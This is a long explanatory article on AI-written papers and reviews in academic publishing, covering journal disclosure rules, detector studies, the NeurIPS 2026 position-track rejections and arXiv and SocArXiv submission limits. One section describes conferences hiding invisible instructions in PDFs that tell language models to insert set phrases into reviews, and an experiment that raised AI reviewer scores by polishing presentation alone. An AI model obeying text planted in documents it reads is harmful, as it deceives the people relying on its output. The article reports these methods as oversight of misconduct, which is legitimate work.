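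The 2.2% is the best figure to compare with He and Bu's, because journals generally want to know what the tool did. It is five times He and Bu's highest quarterly rate but still very low. Zhan and Moore recommend that journals ask which tool was used, at what stage of the work, which parts of the paper it affected and how the authors checked the output. That recommendation is sensible whichever study is closer to the truth.

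### Whether the policies failed

PNAS published He and Bu's study in February 2026. In a letter to the journal, *Policy snapshots cannot establish journal AI-policy failure*, Yibo Wang objected to how the study handled the timing of the policies, the delay before papers appear and the counting of disclosures. He and Bu (2026) answered in *Reply to Wang* that they had already acknowledged most of these problems and had never tried to estimate each policy's effect. They were asking whether the current rules as a whole had produced restraint or public transparency, and they say the rules have not.

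Critics of the disclosure rules are right about transparency, since a disclosure in a cover letter may help an editor but doesn't inform readers. Their case about restraint is weaker, because almost none of the rules require authors to limit their use of AI. A journal that allows AI as long as authors report it gives them no reason to use it less, so AI writing could grow as fast at journals with disclosure rules as at those without, even if every author complied.

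The effect of the policies is also hard to establish because He and Bu know which journals had a policy in January 2025 but not when each one adopted it. If a policy cut AI writing from 15% to 10% in papers submitted after it took effect, but only a fifth of a group's papers were that recent, the group's average would be 14%. A cut of a third would then look like a difference of one percentage point.

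Publication delays make this worse. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* reports that papers in medical education take about 188 days on average to go from submission to publication. At that pace, a paper published in June 2025, the last month of He and Bu's data, was submitted around December 2024, so rules from the second half of 2024 had barely begun to affect published papers. Some journals issued rules even later. *Linguistic shifts in dental scientific writing in the large language model era* notes that the Journal of Dental Research published explicit guidance only in October 2025.

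The comparison group is also unreliable. About half of the journals without a policy in January had one by October. Authors often write a paper before they know which journal will take it, so one journal's rule may change how they write for another.

A better study would compare each journal before and after it adopted its rule, using the submission dates that many journals print. It would also need to show that, before the rules, AI writing was growing at the same rate in journals that adopted them and journals that didn't. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* identifies adoption dates and these earlier trends as the missing evidence.

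### Why authors don't disclose

Authors usually risk more by disclosing AI use than by staying silent. He and Bu suggest that authors fear reviewers will doubt their originality or read them more harshly. *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, a review of organizations' policies, found that only Wiley explicitly says disclosed AI use is not grounds for rejection, and that no organization offered an appeal procedure for authors who think a disclosure counted against them.

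Suppose an author has a 25% chance of acceptance and expects disclosing AI use to lower it to 23%. If the journal rejects anyone it catches hiding AI use, staying silent gives the author a better chance of acceptance unless the chance of being caught is above 8%. A journal could encourage disclosure by checking more papers or by promising, as Wiley does, not to hold a disclosure against anyone. If authors believed the promise, even occasional checks would be enough to make disclosure the better choice.

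There is little sign so far that journals check whether authors follow disclosure rules. JAMA Network Open published 189 articles that Originality.ai would have flagged for AI text and that disclosed no AI use. Many of those flags may be wrong, and the journal would have had to ask the authors to find out, which it could have done. One NeurIPS track did enforce a rule on AI writing in 2026, and preprint servers have narrowed what authors may post.

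Many authors may not know whether a disclosure rule covers them. Of the journals that require disclosure, 96.8% allow AI for writing and editing, but only 62.9% mention checking language and grammar, a much lighter use. *Disclosure is not documentation* finds that some publishers distinguish routine copyediting from more substantive help, but that there is no settled line between the two. An author who asks a chatbot to shorten every paragraph could reasonably call that either one.

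Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, told Bradford that journals should stop exempting "light editing" because nobody can say where it ends. Ending the exemption would make the rule clear but might make disclosures useless. By February 2026, most submissions to Organization Science showed some AI use in their abstracts. If nearly every paper carries the same sentence about AI, editors can't use it to decide which papers need a closer look.

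More detailed rules take honest authors more time to follow. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* points out that even modest use over a writing project can produce hundreds of prompts, and that collecting, redacting and anonymizing them may take many hours. Some authors who would have written one honest sentence will write nothing. He and Bu's own disclosure is a reasonable model. They name the tools and say they used them to sort policies and identify disclosures, and used some of them to polish part of the paper's language. They include no conversation logs.

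Bu and his coauthor described authors' hesitation to disclose AI use as a "cautious approach". Glynn replied, "I would describe it as a lie," and compared it to hiding a conflict of interest. That comparison is fair when a form asks directly about AI and the author answers falsely, but it is too harsh for someone who used AI to fix a few sentences and couldn't tell whether the rule applied.

### More papers at Organization Science

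Even perfect disclosure wouldn't reduce the number of papers editors have to read. The most detailed account of the growth in submissions comes from Organization Science, whose editors studied submissions to their own journal. Gartenberg and colleagues report that submissions were 42% higher in January 2024 to November 2025 than in January 2022 to November 2023. They call the earlier period "before ChatGPT", but it includes the chatbot's first year, so the figure may slightly understate the rise. The pandemic had raised submissions by 20%.

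Papers with little or no AI text in their abstracts became less common over the same period. The editors also checked 230 full manuscripts and found that papers with heavily AI-written abstracts used AI throughout. Many papers with human-looking abstracts also had a lot of AI text in the body, so checking only abstracts probably underestimates AI use.

Incentives explain part of the increase. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas launched a list of leading business journals, and some schools responded by changing where they published. AI writing has risen more in submissions from those schools than from others. An author under pressure to publish in a few journals gains more from a tool that produces papers faster.

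In this study, 3.2% of papers whose abstracts scored above 70% AI were invited to revise, compared with 11.9% of those scoring below 15%. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because about a third of the heavily AI-written papers that went to reviewers were still awaiting a decision, compared with 6% of the others. Among reviewed papers with a decision, 15% of the heavily AI-written ones were invited to revise, against 23% of the others. Editors had already rejected most of the weaker AI papers before peer review.

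Teams based entirely in non-English-speaking countries had a desk rejection rate about 32 percentage points higher than other teams, after accounting for readability and AI use. Using AI did not narrow the gap, although these teams might be expected to benefit from it most. Location is a rough stand-in for a team's English, and the gap may come from differences in topics or methods. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who defends AI drafting as a way to make publishing fairer.

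Other journals report similar pressure. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) found that editors made 1.69 desk rejections for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025, and that rejections were growing faster than submissions. Achim describes a model by Bergstrom and Gross in which more submissions make reviewing less accurate, which in turn encourages authors to submit more.

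### Limits and fees

Several journals have responded by limiting submissions. According to Lawford, Transactions on Machine Learning Research did so after submissions tripled in a year and many people sent four to six papers within a week or two.

| Journal | Limit |
|---|---|
| Transactions on Machine Learning Research | Annual quota per author since July 2026 |
| Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory | Three submissions a year per listed author from January 2027, with at most two desk rejections |
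| The Accounting Review | Eight first-round submissions per author in any 24 months |
| California Management Review | A fee since September 2026, after caps proved insufficient |

Lawford also works out when a quota selects better papers than a fee. Suppose every author has ten manuscripts, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the journal can review an average of two from each. Under a quota of two, the submitted papers average 0.86. If the journal sets a fee at which authors submit only papers above 0.8, it gets the same number of papers, and their average is 0.90. The fee does better because an author with four excellent papers can submit all four, and an author with none submits nothing.

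That assumes the fee deters everyone equally. In Lawford's example, if authors' sensitivity to the fee varies by more than about 15% around the average, the quota selects better papers. Real differences are surely larger, since some universities pay fees and others don't. As AI increases the number of manuscripts, the journal also has to keep raising the fee to hold its workload constant, until some authors can no longer afford to submit.

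### When good prose stops meaning much

A study by Kusumegi and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, examined preprints on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, a server used mainly by social scientists. *AI-Augmented Peer Review and Scientific Productivity* (2026) reports that the study linked adopting language models to 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. The data end in June 2024, before much better models came out. The study also linked more sophisticated prose to lower odds of publication among AI-assisted papers.

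At Organization Science, a paper one standard deviation more readable than average was still 2 to 3 percentage points less likely to be desk-rejected. The AI-written abstracts were harder to read because they used longer words and more jargon, but they also had fewer passive sentences and fewer hedges such as "might". This makes them sound confident, which a hurried editor may mistake for competence.

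*Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) models the value of a journal's approval when good presentation takes almost no effort. In the model, a journal adds to knowledge only if its reviewers give presentation little enough weight relative to substance. Otherwise, authors gain more by polishing marginal papers than by doing better research. The paper cites a trial in which referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts and 10 of 16 corrected versions, so their objections were almost useless for identifying which papers had errors.

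AI reviewers have the same weakness. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly rewrote a paper's presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments, without changing its evidence. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points on a ten-point scale. In a separate study, giving auditors the code, logs and execution records as well as the paper raised their accuracy from 55% to 82%.

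### Rejecting bad papers for being bad

The political scientist Kevin Munger thinks editors should judge submissions by their quality instead of policing how authors write. After journals declined to act on his warnings, he published a post in December 2026 called *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*.

An editor who rejects a paper for a weak argument doesn't need a detector, can't falsely accuse anyone of using AI and doesn't have to decide whether a chatbot edited or drafted a paragraph. Authors also have less reason to hide their AI use. Editors at Organization Science seem to have already judged papers this way when they rejected most of the heavily AI-written ones.

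But judging quality takes reviewing time, which journals are short of. Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that more than 30% of the journal's reviews show some AI involvement and that editors now have to spend more time on each manuscript. Quality is also harder to judge in a research paper than in an essay, because a fabricated experiment can look as good as a real one. Journals that follow Munger's advice would therefore do well to require data and code with the text, and to have someone run the code on the data before reviewers read the paper.

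## NeurIPS 2026: a conference track that enforced a human-writing rule

In 2026 the chairs of one NeurIPS track rejected 178 submissions before peer review because the papers appeared to break a rule about AI writing. This was nearly the opposite of Munger's advice, which requires someone to read a paper before deciding that it is bad. Conferences matter more in machine learning than in most fields because they review full papers and because researchers often value acceptance as highly as publication in a good journal.

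### Copy-editing only

The track takes position papers, which, instead of reporting results, argue for a view about what the field should do. In its call for papers, NeurIPS let authors use AI in their research but required people to write the paper itself, with AI limited to "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. Reviewers had to promise not to write their reviews with AI.

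The rule covered only this track. According to *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), NeurIPS otherwise doesn't require authors to document help with spelling, grammar or editing, and asks them to describe a language model only when it is an important or unusual part of their method.

The track's chairs, Alex Lu, Seth Lazar and David Rugamer, explained their reasons on the NeurIPS blog. They wrote that AI-generated text is often slick but can drift from what the authors meant, and that authors who submit it unchecked leave the checking to reviewers. Even when the text makes sense, it is unclear who deserves credit for it. The chairs accept that an author could verify every line and use the model only to rephrase. But reviewers can't see whether that happened, and the chairs stopped trusting authors' declarations because so many submissions seemed to break the rule.

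If each of the 178 rejected papers would have taken four reviewers three hours each, the rejections saved volunteers about 2,100 hours. But careless papers written by humans also waste reviewers' time, and an AI-written paper that was carefully checked may not. The chairs are using whether AI wrote the text as a proxy for the author's care, because they can measure AI use but not care.

Some reviewers make the same choice individually. Signatories of the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review papers whose prose seems mostly AI-generated, because such prose gives them less reason to assume that the claims reflect the authors' judgment. They don't want this to be the long-term solution, and they ask conferences and journals to find better ways to establish that authors stand behind a paper before sending it to reviewers.

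### Three times as many perfect scores

The chairs scanned the submissions with Pangram 3.3.2 and found that 273 of 969 (28.2%) scored 100%. They then scanned papers from the previous year, from the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets, and from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble many position papers.

| Papers | Number scanned | Scored 50% or more | Scored 90% or more | Scored 100% |
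|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| Position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| Evaluations and datasets, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Evaluations and datasets, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

The share of position papers scoring 100% more than tripled in the year the rule took effect. The rule may still have deterred some authors, because AI writing also rose steeply in the other NeurIPS track. Position papers had higher scores in both years, perhaps because a chatbot can write a whole argument from a prompt, while a dataset paper also requires a dataset. The position paper track had also grown since its first year, when it received nearly 700 initial submissions (NeurIPS, 2025).

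The 2025 FAccT figures are of limited use for comparison because they cover accepted papers, after peer review had removed the weakest work, while the NeurIPS figures cover submissions. The 2022 FAccT papers are more useful because they predate ChatGPT, so any flag would have been an error.

### What zero in 159 can prove

The chairs cited audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%. Zero flags among 159 human papers is consistent with that figure but can't confirm it. A test of this size would produce no flags 85% of the time if the true rate were 0.1%, and 20% of the time if it were 1%. Only rates above about 1.9% are implausible at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the chairs would have needed about 3,000 human papers with no flags.

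The control rules out false positives as the main explanation for the scores. At a false-positive rate of 1.9%, Pangram would wrongly flag about 18 of the 969 papers if people had written them all, but more than 400 scored at least 90%.

A larger independent test supports the chairs' figure more directly. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, or 0.02% (95% interval up to 0.11%). Pangram also missed between 26.5% and 45.2% of abstracts that language models had rewritten, depending on the field, so its errors mostly favor authors who use AI.

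But the human texts in both tests were written without AI. The authors most at risk under the NeurIPS rule had used AI only for copy-editing, which the rule allowed, and might have looked like authors who used it for more.

### Smaller windows and ten passages

Because Pangram's default windows can exaggerate AI use, the chairs reran the software with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers with signs of AI in at least 90% of their text fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, but the share with signs of AI in at least half of their text fell only from 70.5% to 62.3%.

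To see how much AI text the shorter windows missed, the chairs tested them on ten position papers written entirely by ChatGPT. With the default windows, all ten scored 100%. With 100-word windows, they averaged 91%, and only seven reached 90%. With 50-word windows, none reached 90%. The chairs chose 100 words as a compromise. At that length, a 90% threshold would miss about three in ten fully generated papers, though with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

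The chairs also tested whether Pangram could distinguish permitted uses of AI from forbidden ones. They took a random 100-word passage from each of ten 2022 FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 work on it in different ways, some allowed under their rule and some not.

| Chairs' classification | What GPT-5.5 did |
|---|---|
| Clearly permissible | Proofread; made light edits for clarity |
| Borderline | Reworded heavily; reorganized the argument's presentation; took turns editing with a person; translated |
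| Clearly impermissible | Wrote the passage from a one-sentence plan; changed the argument; wrote a new passage, with or without minor human edits |

Pangram flagged none of the passages with permissible edits, and it flagged the clearly impermissible uses. In another test, GPT-5.5 completed each passage from its opening. Pangram never flagged a passage when the model had written 20% of it or less. That is about one sentence in a 100-word passage, so an author who let a chatbot write a sentence in every paragraph would break the rule but probably go undetected.

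Ten passages are too few to settle how safe copy-editing is. None of the ten was flagged, but the true rate could still be as high as 26%. This uncertainty matters less because the chairs judged whole papers. A 5,000-word paper has about 50 windows, and 40 must be flagged for a score of 80%. If each window independently had a 26% chance of being flagged, a paper would almost never reach that score.

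The windows of one paper aren't independent, though, because they share an author. Suppose one author in 20 has a writing style that Pangram mistakes for AI throughout a paper after a chatbot polishes it. A test of ten authors would miss this problem 60% of the time. If 500 authors had used AI only for copy-editing, the chairs would have wrongly flagged about 25 of them. They already had 159 suitable FAccT papers, and editing and scanning a passage from each would have taken little effort.

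*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 50,156 peer reviews in which five detectors often labeled human-written reviews as AI-written after a language model had polished them. The chairs' test suggests that Pangram does better, at least on published English prose, but a copy-editing model would change more in a passage by a less fluent writer.

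### Who could appeal

The chairs set thresholds that combined the score with other evidence.

| Pangram score | Additional condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejection without appeal | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author submitted several solo papers, at least one above this threshold, or an author had another desk rejection | Rejection without appeal | 79 |
| 50% or more | The author denied using AI or didn't declare it | Rejection without appeal | 22 |
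| 80% to just under 90% | None | Rejection unless the authors prove compliance | 123 |

The 178 outright rejections were 18.4% of submissions, and the 123 requests for evidence were another 12.7%. Some of the chairs' counts don't reconcile. They give the number of submissions as both 969 and 971. With either total, 12.7% is about 123 papers scoring at least 90%, but only 77 appear in the top row. The others may be in the next two rows.

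The thresholds in the third row favor authors who disclosed AI use. Those who declared AI copy-editing faced rejection at a Pangram score of 80% or more, while those who denied using AI faced it at 50% or more. At newspapers, by contrast, contributors who admitted using AI have sometimes fared worse than those who denied it. But an author who truthfully declared no AI use could not appeal if Pangram misjudged the paper, even at a score of 55%. With a false positive rate near 0.02%, there was probably no such author among the 969.

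The condition about other papers is harder to defend. Someone who submits several solo position papers at once is more likely to have generated them with AI, so the chairs could reasonably treat that as evidence. But a student whose professor had a different paper rejected also lost the right to appeal, while other students with the same score kept it. The chairs could have treated a coauthor's record as grounds for suspicion and still heard the student's explanation.

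### Before and after AI

The 123 authors had until June 15 to send a link to an online copy of their paper with its version history. They had to identify a version from before they used AI, one from just after the heaviest AI edits, and the one they submitted. They also had to show that the AI edits added no new substance and that people had checked the result. The chairs said they might consider equivalent evidence.

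The call for papers had asked for a declaration but hadn't told authors to keep a version history. Someone whose writing program saved only the latest file could have followed the rule and still had little to send. The chairs expect such audit trails to become normal, and asking for them would be fairer if authors knew about them before they started writing.

An author could also pass the appeal while breaking the rule. If a chatbot reworded every sentence of a human draft without changing the argument, and the author checked the result, the version history might be enough to pass, even though the chatbot had done far more than copy-editing. But the appeal comes closer to addressing the chairs' concern, which was whether a person had thought the paper through.

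The chairs put the burden of proof on authors because responsible heavy users of AI often can't be told apart from irresponsible ones, and the chairs think the research community shouldn't have to sort them out. That is fair to authors who chose to use AI heavily, but less fair to those the detector wrongly puts in that group, who must meet the same burden.

Researchers who work in a second language are the hardest case, because the chairs classed the help they need most, translation and heavy rewording, as borderline. Suppose a researcher writes a paper in Korean, has a chatbot translate it and checks the English. Her Korean draft would be ideal evidence of what she thought before she used AI. She could send the draft to the chairs if the translation scored 85%, but at 92% they would reject the paper without looking at the draft.

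NeurIPS scheduled final decisions for September 24 but appears not to have published how many of the 123 authors appealed or how many of those appeals succeeded. Those numbers would be the best check on the thresholds. If most of the authors produced convincing histories, some of the papers the chairs rejected at similar scores without appeal had probably followed the rule too.

### Asking authors about their papers

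Editors can also find out whether authors understand their papers by talking to them. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research, picked ten papers heading for desk rejection and invited their authors to a call. According to *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, one author withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one didn't turn up. In the other seven calls, Shah asked what problem the paper addressed, what a symbol meant and how the results supported the claims. In three of them, the authors couldn't answer such basic questions. The journal rejected all ten papers.

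Shah chose papers that already looked bad, so the experiment can't show how common such authors are. He also didn't need to know who had typed the text, and an author who wrote with a chatbot but understood the work could have passed. A half-hour call about each of the 301 papers that the NeurIPS chairs suspected would have taken about 150 hours in total, which is a lot for a few organizers but far less than reviewing the papers.

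### Hidden instructions for reviewers

Conference reviewers are mostly authors themselves, and many use chatbots both to write papers and to review them. In late 2025, Pangram scanned the papers and reviews of ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Pangram rated 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and 9% of the papers as more than half AI-generated. Authors could therefore receive a chatbot's review with no sign that the reviewer had read the paper or the review.

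*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML, a third large conference, caught some of these reviewers with hidden instructions. Reviewers worked under one of two policies, a complete ban on language models or permission to use them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. No reviewer who had insisted on using AI was under the ban. The organizers added an instruction to each paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, telling a language model to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use the right pair by chance.

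The organizers found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people under the ban, and a person checked each case. They then rejected 497 papers by 398 of these reviewers, who had agreed to review in return for submitting. They estimated a one in 10,000 chance of even one false accusation across all the reviews under the ban.

This is much stronger evidence than a detector score, because it shows that a reviewer gave the paper to a language model. The NeurIPS chairs couldn't have set the same trap for authors, because authors don't work from a file that the organizers supply. The trap also catches only careless people. Kim and colleagues report that it flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the ban. In an anonymous survey that excluded those already caught, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model. Pangram classified only 52% of a sample of reviews under the ban as human-written.

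### Whether banning AI changes reviews

ICML also randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to each policy. Kim and colleagues found almost no difference in outcomes. Papers under the ban had a 27.0% acceptance rate, compared with 26.5% for the others. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively, on a six-point scale. Reviews were about 7% longer when reviewers could use AI.

The experiment measured the effect of the policies, which is smaller than the effect of AI use because the ban changed only about 13 reviews in 100. Among randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram rated 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% without it. If using AI raised the score a reviewer gave by half a point, the average score would differ by about 0.06 between the policies, which is within the study's margin of error. Reviewers' own reports showed a much larger difference in AI use between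 the two policies. If those reports are accurate, the study would have been more likely to detect an effect of AI use.

In the survey, 36.5% of reviewers who had permission to use AI admitted at least one forbidden use, and many were unsure which uses were allowed.

### How other conferences treat reviewers

Conferences' rules on reviewers' use of AI range from a full ban to permission with disclosure. CVPR, a computer vision conference, banned reviewers from using AI at all in 2026, according to Kim and colleagues.

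| Conference | May reviewers use AI? | How organizers check |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | Not at all, or only for understanding papers and polishing reviews, depending on the reviewer | Hidden instructions |
| NeurIPS 2026, position papers | Not for writing reviews | Unclear |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | For background research, but not by uploading papers to ordinary chatbots | Hidden instructions |
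| ICLR 2026 | Yes, with disclosure | Detectors to pick out cases, then human judgment |
| ICLR 2027 | Yes, with disclosure and the reviewer's original assessment | Detectors and a comparison with that assessment |

The hidden instructions that NeurIPS used to catch AI reviewers annoyed some honest reviewers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that computer scientist Sören Auer found the instructions when he converted a PDF into a Word file. He assumed the authors had planted them to influence AI reviewers and initially rejected the paper. When he found them in a second paper too, he realized the organizers were responsible. NeurIPS told reviewers who noticed the instructions not to penalize authors, but some reviewers may have penalized them without asking.

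A person might easily write the telltale phrases that The Transmitter quotes, such as "The claims of the paper". If NeurIPS relied on a few phrases like that, its evidence would be much weaker than ICML's. The organizers declined to give details because that would make the trap less effective. Auer objects that the trap treats reviewers as suspects. Shah, who ran the ICML version, says researchers there overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of pasted AI reviews.

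After the 2025 scan, ICLR (2025) said it would use detectors only to flag reviews for a closer look, and would rely on the senior researchers who oversee reviewing to identify the poor ones. It asked authors to report reviews with false claims or invented references. ICLR's 2026 rules already required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model, so a paper that needed no AI statement in the NeurIPS main track could need one at ICLR.

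For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses AI on a review to submit their own unaided assessment and their exchanges with the model. The organizers may reject all of a reviewer's papers if the final review differs substantially from that assessment. This requirement resembles the NeurIPS chairs' demand for version history, but reviewers know about it before they write. The policy also suggests that reviewers submit their unaided assessment as the review, since the organizers and authors would rather read that.

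## arXiv and SocArXiv: narrowing what may be posted

Researchers can usually post a paper that a conference has rejected on a preprint server, where anyone can read and cite it. But the 178 position papers that NeurIPS rejected can't be posted in the computer science section of arXiv, the main server for physics, mathematics and computer science, unless a journal or another conference accepts them first. arXiv introduced that rule in October 2025 and has since tightened its rules on who may post and how often. SocArXiv, a smaller server for the social sciences, also no longer accepts several kinds of paper. Under most of these rules, moderators don't have to work out whether a chatbot wrote a submission.

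### One minute per paper

arXiv relies on hundreds of volunteer moderators, who are experts in their subjects. They check that a paper is in the right category and likely to interest professional researchers. If they see no problem, they do nothing and the paper goes online. arXiv's page for volunteers, *Volunteer Moderators*, explains that they are not referees and that a typical day may mean screening ten papers in about ten minutes.

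At that pace, the 40,363 papers that arXiv received in September 2026 would take about 670 hours to screen. If one expert spent three hours reviewing each paper, the month's submissions would take about 121,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 700 people.

SocArXiv's volunteers do a similar check. Under its *Moderation Policy* (2025), they search the internet to see whether someone else has claimed the work, and they reject papers that are fraudulent or not even "minimally informative". They don't review the quality of the research, and they don't have the capacity to question authors before deciding.

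Moderators can screen papers quickly only if bad ones are easy to recognize. The research institute Data & Society reports that arXiv's moderators used to skim 10 to 15 abstracts a day but now see polished papers full of meaningless citations. Without more careful reading, these papers can "frequently be impossible to spot". The share of papers that arXiv rejects used to be low and stable but has risen sharply since 2023.

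### Review articles and position papers

On October 31, 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Authors must send proof of acceptance, and without it arXiv will probably reject the paper, according to The Decoder. Neither type was ever on arXiv's list of official content types. The rule doesn't affect ordinary research papers, although 404 Media corrected a story that suggested it did.

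arXiv blamed low-effort papers written with language models. A chatbot can summarize a field or argue for a position without running an experiment or proving a theorem, so these were the easiest papers to mass-produce.

arXiv had received a record 26,000 submissions in September 2025. The monthly figure had taken eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and it took only two more years to double again. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of its latest limit, adds that the September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Restricting two types of paper in one section clearly wasn't enough to hold down the total.

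### Endorsements, bans and a monthly limit

Until January 2026, an email address from a reputable university or research institute was enough for a first submission to arXiv. Since January 21, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, as Library Learning Space (2026) reported. The astronomer Ralph Wijers, who chaired arXiv's editorial council at the time, described the change as an attempt to reduce fraudulent submissions. An endorser should know the author or look at the paper, but doesn't have to check that the work is correct. Since February, arXiv has also required a full English version of every paper, not just an English abstract. Slator, which covers the translation industry, reports that arXiv did this partly because its moderators may not read the original language.

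In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who then chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced a standard penalty for authors who don't check what a language model wrote for them. All the listed authors lose the right to post for a year. After that, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before they can post them, as arXiv requires for review articles in computer science. The evidence must be "incontrovertible", and Dietterich's examples, quoted by 404 Media, include invented references and a leftover chatbot comment asking whether the user would like any changes. A section chair has to confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal, according to The Next Web.

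The most recent change, which took effect on October 1, limits each person to two submissions per calendar month and three papers under consideration at once. According to a summary by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), the limit covers all subjects combined and includes rejected papers, but not papers that a coauthor submits. Dietterich told Gault (2026) that a relatively small share of authors were taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time with low-quality papers, which could delay good papers by days or weeks.

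These rules are in force in December 2026:

| Since | Rule | Who it affects |
|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2025 | Review articles and position papers need prior acceptance after peer review | Computer science authors |
| January 21, 2026 | Endorsement by an established author | First-time authors in a field |
| February 1, 2026 | Full English version | Authors writing in other languages |
| May 14, 2026 | One-year ban, then peer review before posting | Authors who leave clear signs of unchecked AI output |
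| October 1, 2026 | Two submissions a month, three active at once | Everyone |

arXiv still lets authors use AI, including for drafting, as long as they report any significant use and take full responsibility for the result.

### A record month under the limit

arXiv received 42,152 papers in October, the first month of the new limit, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported. That was a new record, 4.4% more than in September, though October also has an extra day. Submissions had been growing by an average of about 3.7% a month over the previous year, so the limit had no obvious effect on the total.

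If 500 people had each been sending ten papers a month, the limit would have removed 4,000 papers, or about a tenth of September's total. Perhaps far fewer people were submitting that many, or their coauthors submitted the extra papers, as the blogger telescoper (2026) predicted large collaborations would do. Growth may also come mostly from people who submit one or two papers each, whom a personal limit doesn't affect.

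The limit could still help moderators if it kept out the worst papers. Because rejected papers count toward it, authors have a reason to submit their best work, which is how a quota raises quality in Lawford's model. The rejection rate and the number of support tickets are therefore the figures to watch. Boboris calls the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools and decides how many papers an author using AI should be able to post.

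Avasthi (2026), who writes about open science, objects that the number of volunteers now determines how much science enters the record each month. She argues that researchers with AI tools and automated labs can get from a question to a result in days, and that their work is still human science. Her blog post discloses that Claude organized her complaints into a draft, which she then revised. Her objection will become stronger as AI speeds up good research as well as bad. But arXiv still needs people to check papers, and without a limit, an author with one good paper a year has to wait behind people who submit ten bad ones a month.

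### SocArXiv pauses papers about AI

SocArXiv has a similar problem but is much smaller. It accepted 3,162 new papers in 2025, 20% more than in 2024. In fall 2025 it started requiring submitting authors to link a public ORCID profile, an online record that identifies a researcher, with the same name as on the paper. It also stopped accepting arts and humanities papers, partly because many of the junk and AI-written submissions were about religion, philosophy and languages, subjects its moderators weren't trained to judge.

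In November 2025, SocArXiv paused submissions of papers about AI for 90 days. The pause covered papers that tested or proposed AI models and papers that theorized about the future of AI. Moderators made exceptions for papers that a peer-reviewed journal had already accepted and, case by case, for empirical research on AI in society, such as a study of how AI affects workers in an organization. SocArXiv's director, the sociologist Philip Cohen, says the pause was meant to ease pressure on moderators, encourage authors to post elsewhere and give the server time to write a policy.

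The pause applied to papers on the basis of their subject, regardless of how they were written. It excluded an essay on the future of AI written entirely by a philosopher, while a chatbot's paper on divorce rates went through ordinary moderation. The rule was crude, but a moderator could apply it after reading a title. Submissions continued to grow. SocArXiv accepted 355 new papers in the 30 days to mid-February 2026, a pace of about 4,300 a year.

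### The policy of March 2026

While SocArXiv was still working on its policy, Cohen (2026) described a submission he found hard to decide on. The paper was boring and unoriginal, but it was coherent, its statistics seemed competent and its citations appeared to be real, so SocArXiv would have accepted it a few years earlier. The author disclosed that AI tools had written the code, searched the literature, advised on statistics and drafted almost all of the text, but claimed to have chosen the research question, interpreted the results and checked every citation. Cohen thought he would have accepted a paper that used AI for any one of the first three tasks, but he wasn't sure about one that used it for all four.

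SocArXiv's *AI Policy*, dated March 8, 2026, settles the question by forbidding authors to use generated text verbatim.

| Status | Examples |
|---|---|
| Allowed if disclosed and documented | Translation, copy-editing, formatting, dictation software, data analysis; literature searches and organizing ideas, if the paper also reports original research |
| Forbidden | Generated text used verbatim; invented or simulated human subjects; a chatbot as coauthor or interviewee; output the author hasn't thoroughly checked |
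| Refused whoever wrote it | Superficial "proposed framework" papers; overviews of earlier work that add nothing |

SocArXiv may make exceptions to the last row for peer-reviewed work or after an appeal. It rejects papers whose authors don't disclose AI use or give an implausible disclosure, and it bans authors for fraud, plagiarism or repeated violations.

SocArXiv accepts a chatbot's translation if the author discloses it, and moderators may ask for the original. This rule is more generous than the one at NeurIPS, which rejected submissions with a high enough detector score without looking at the original draft.

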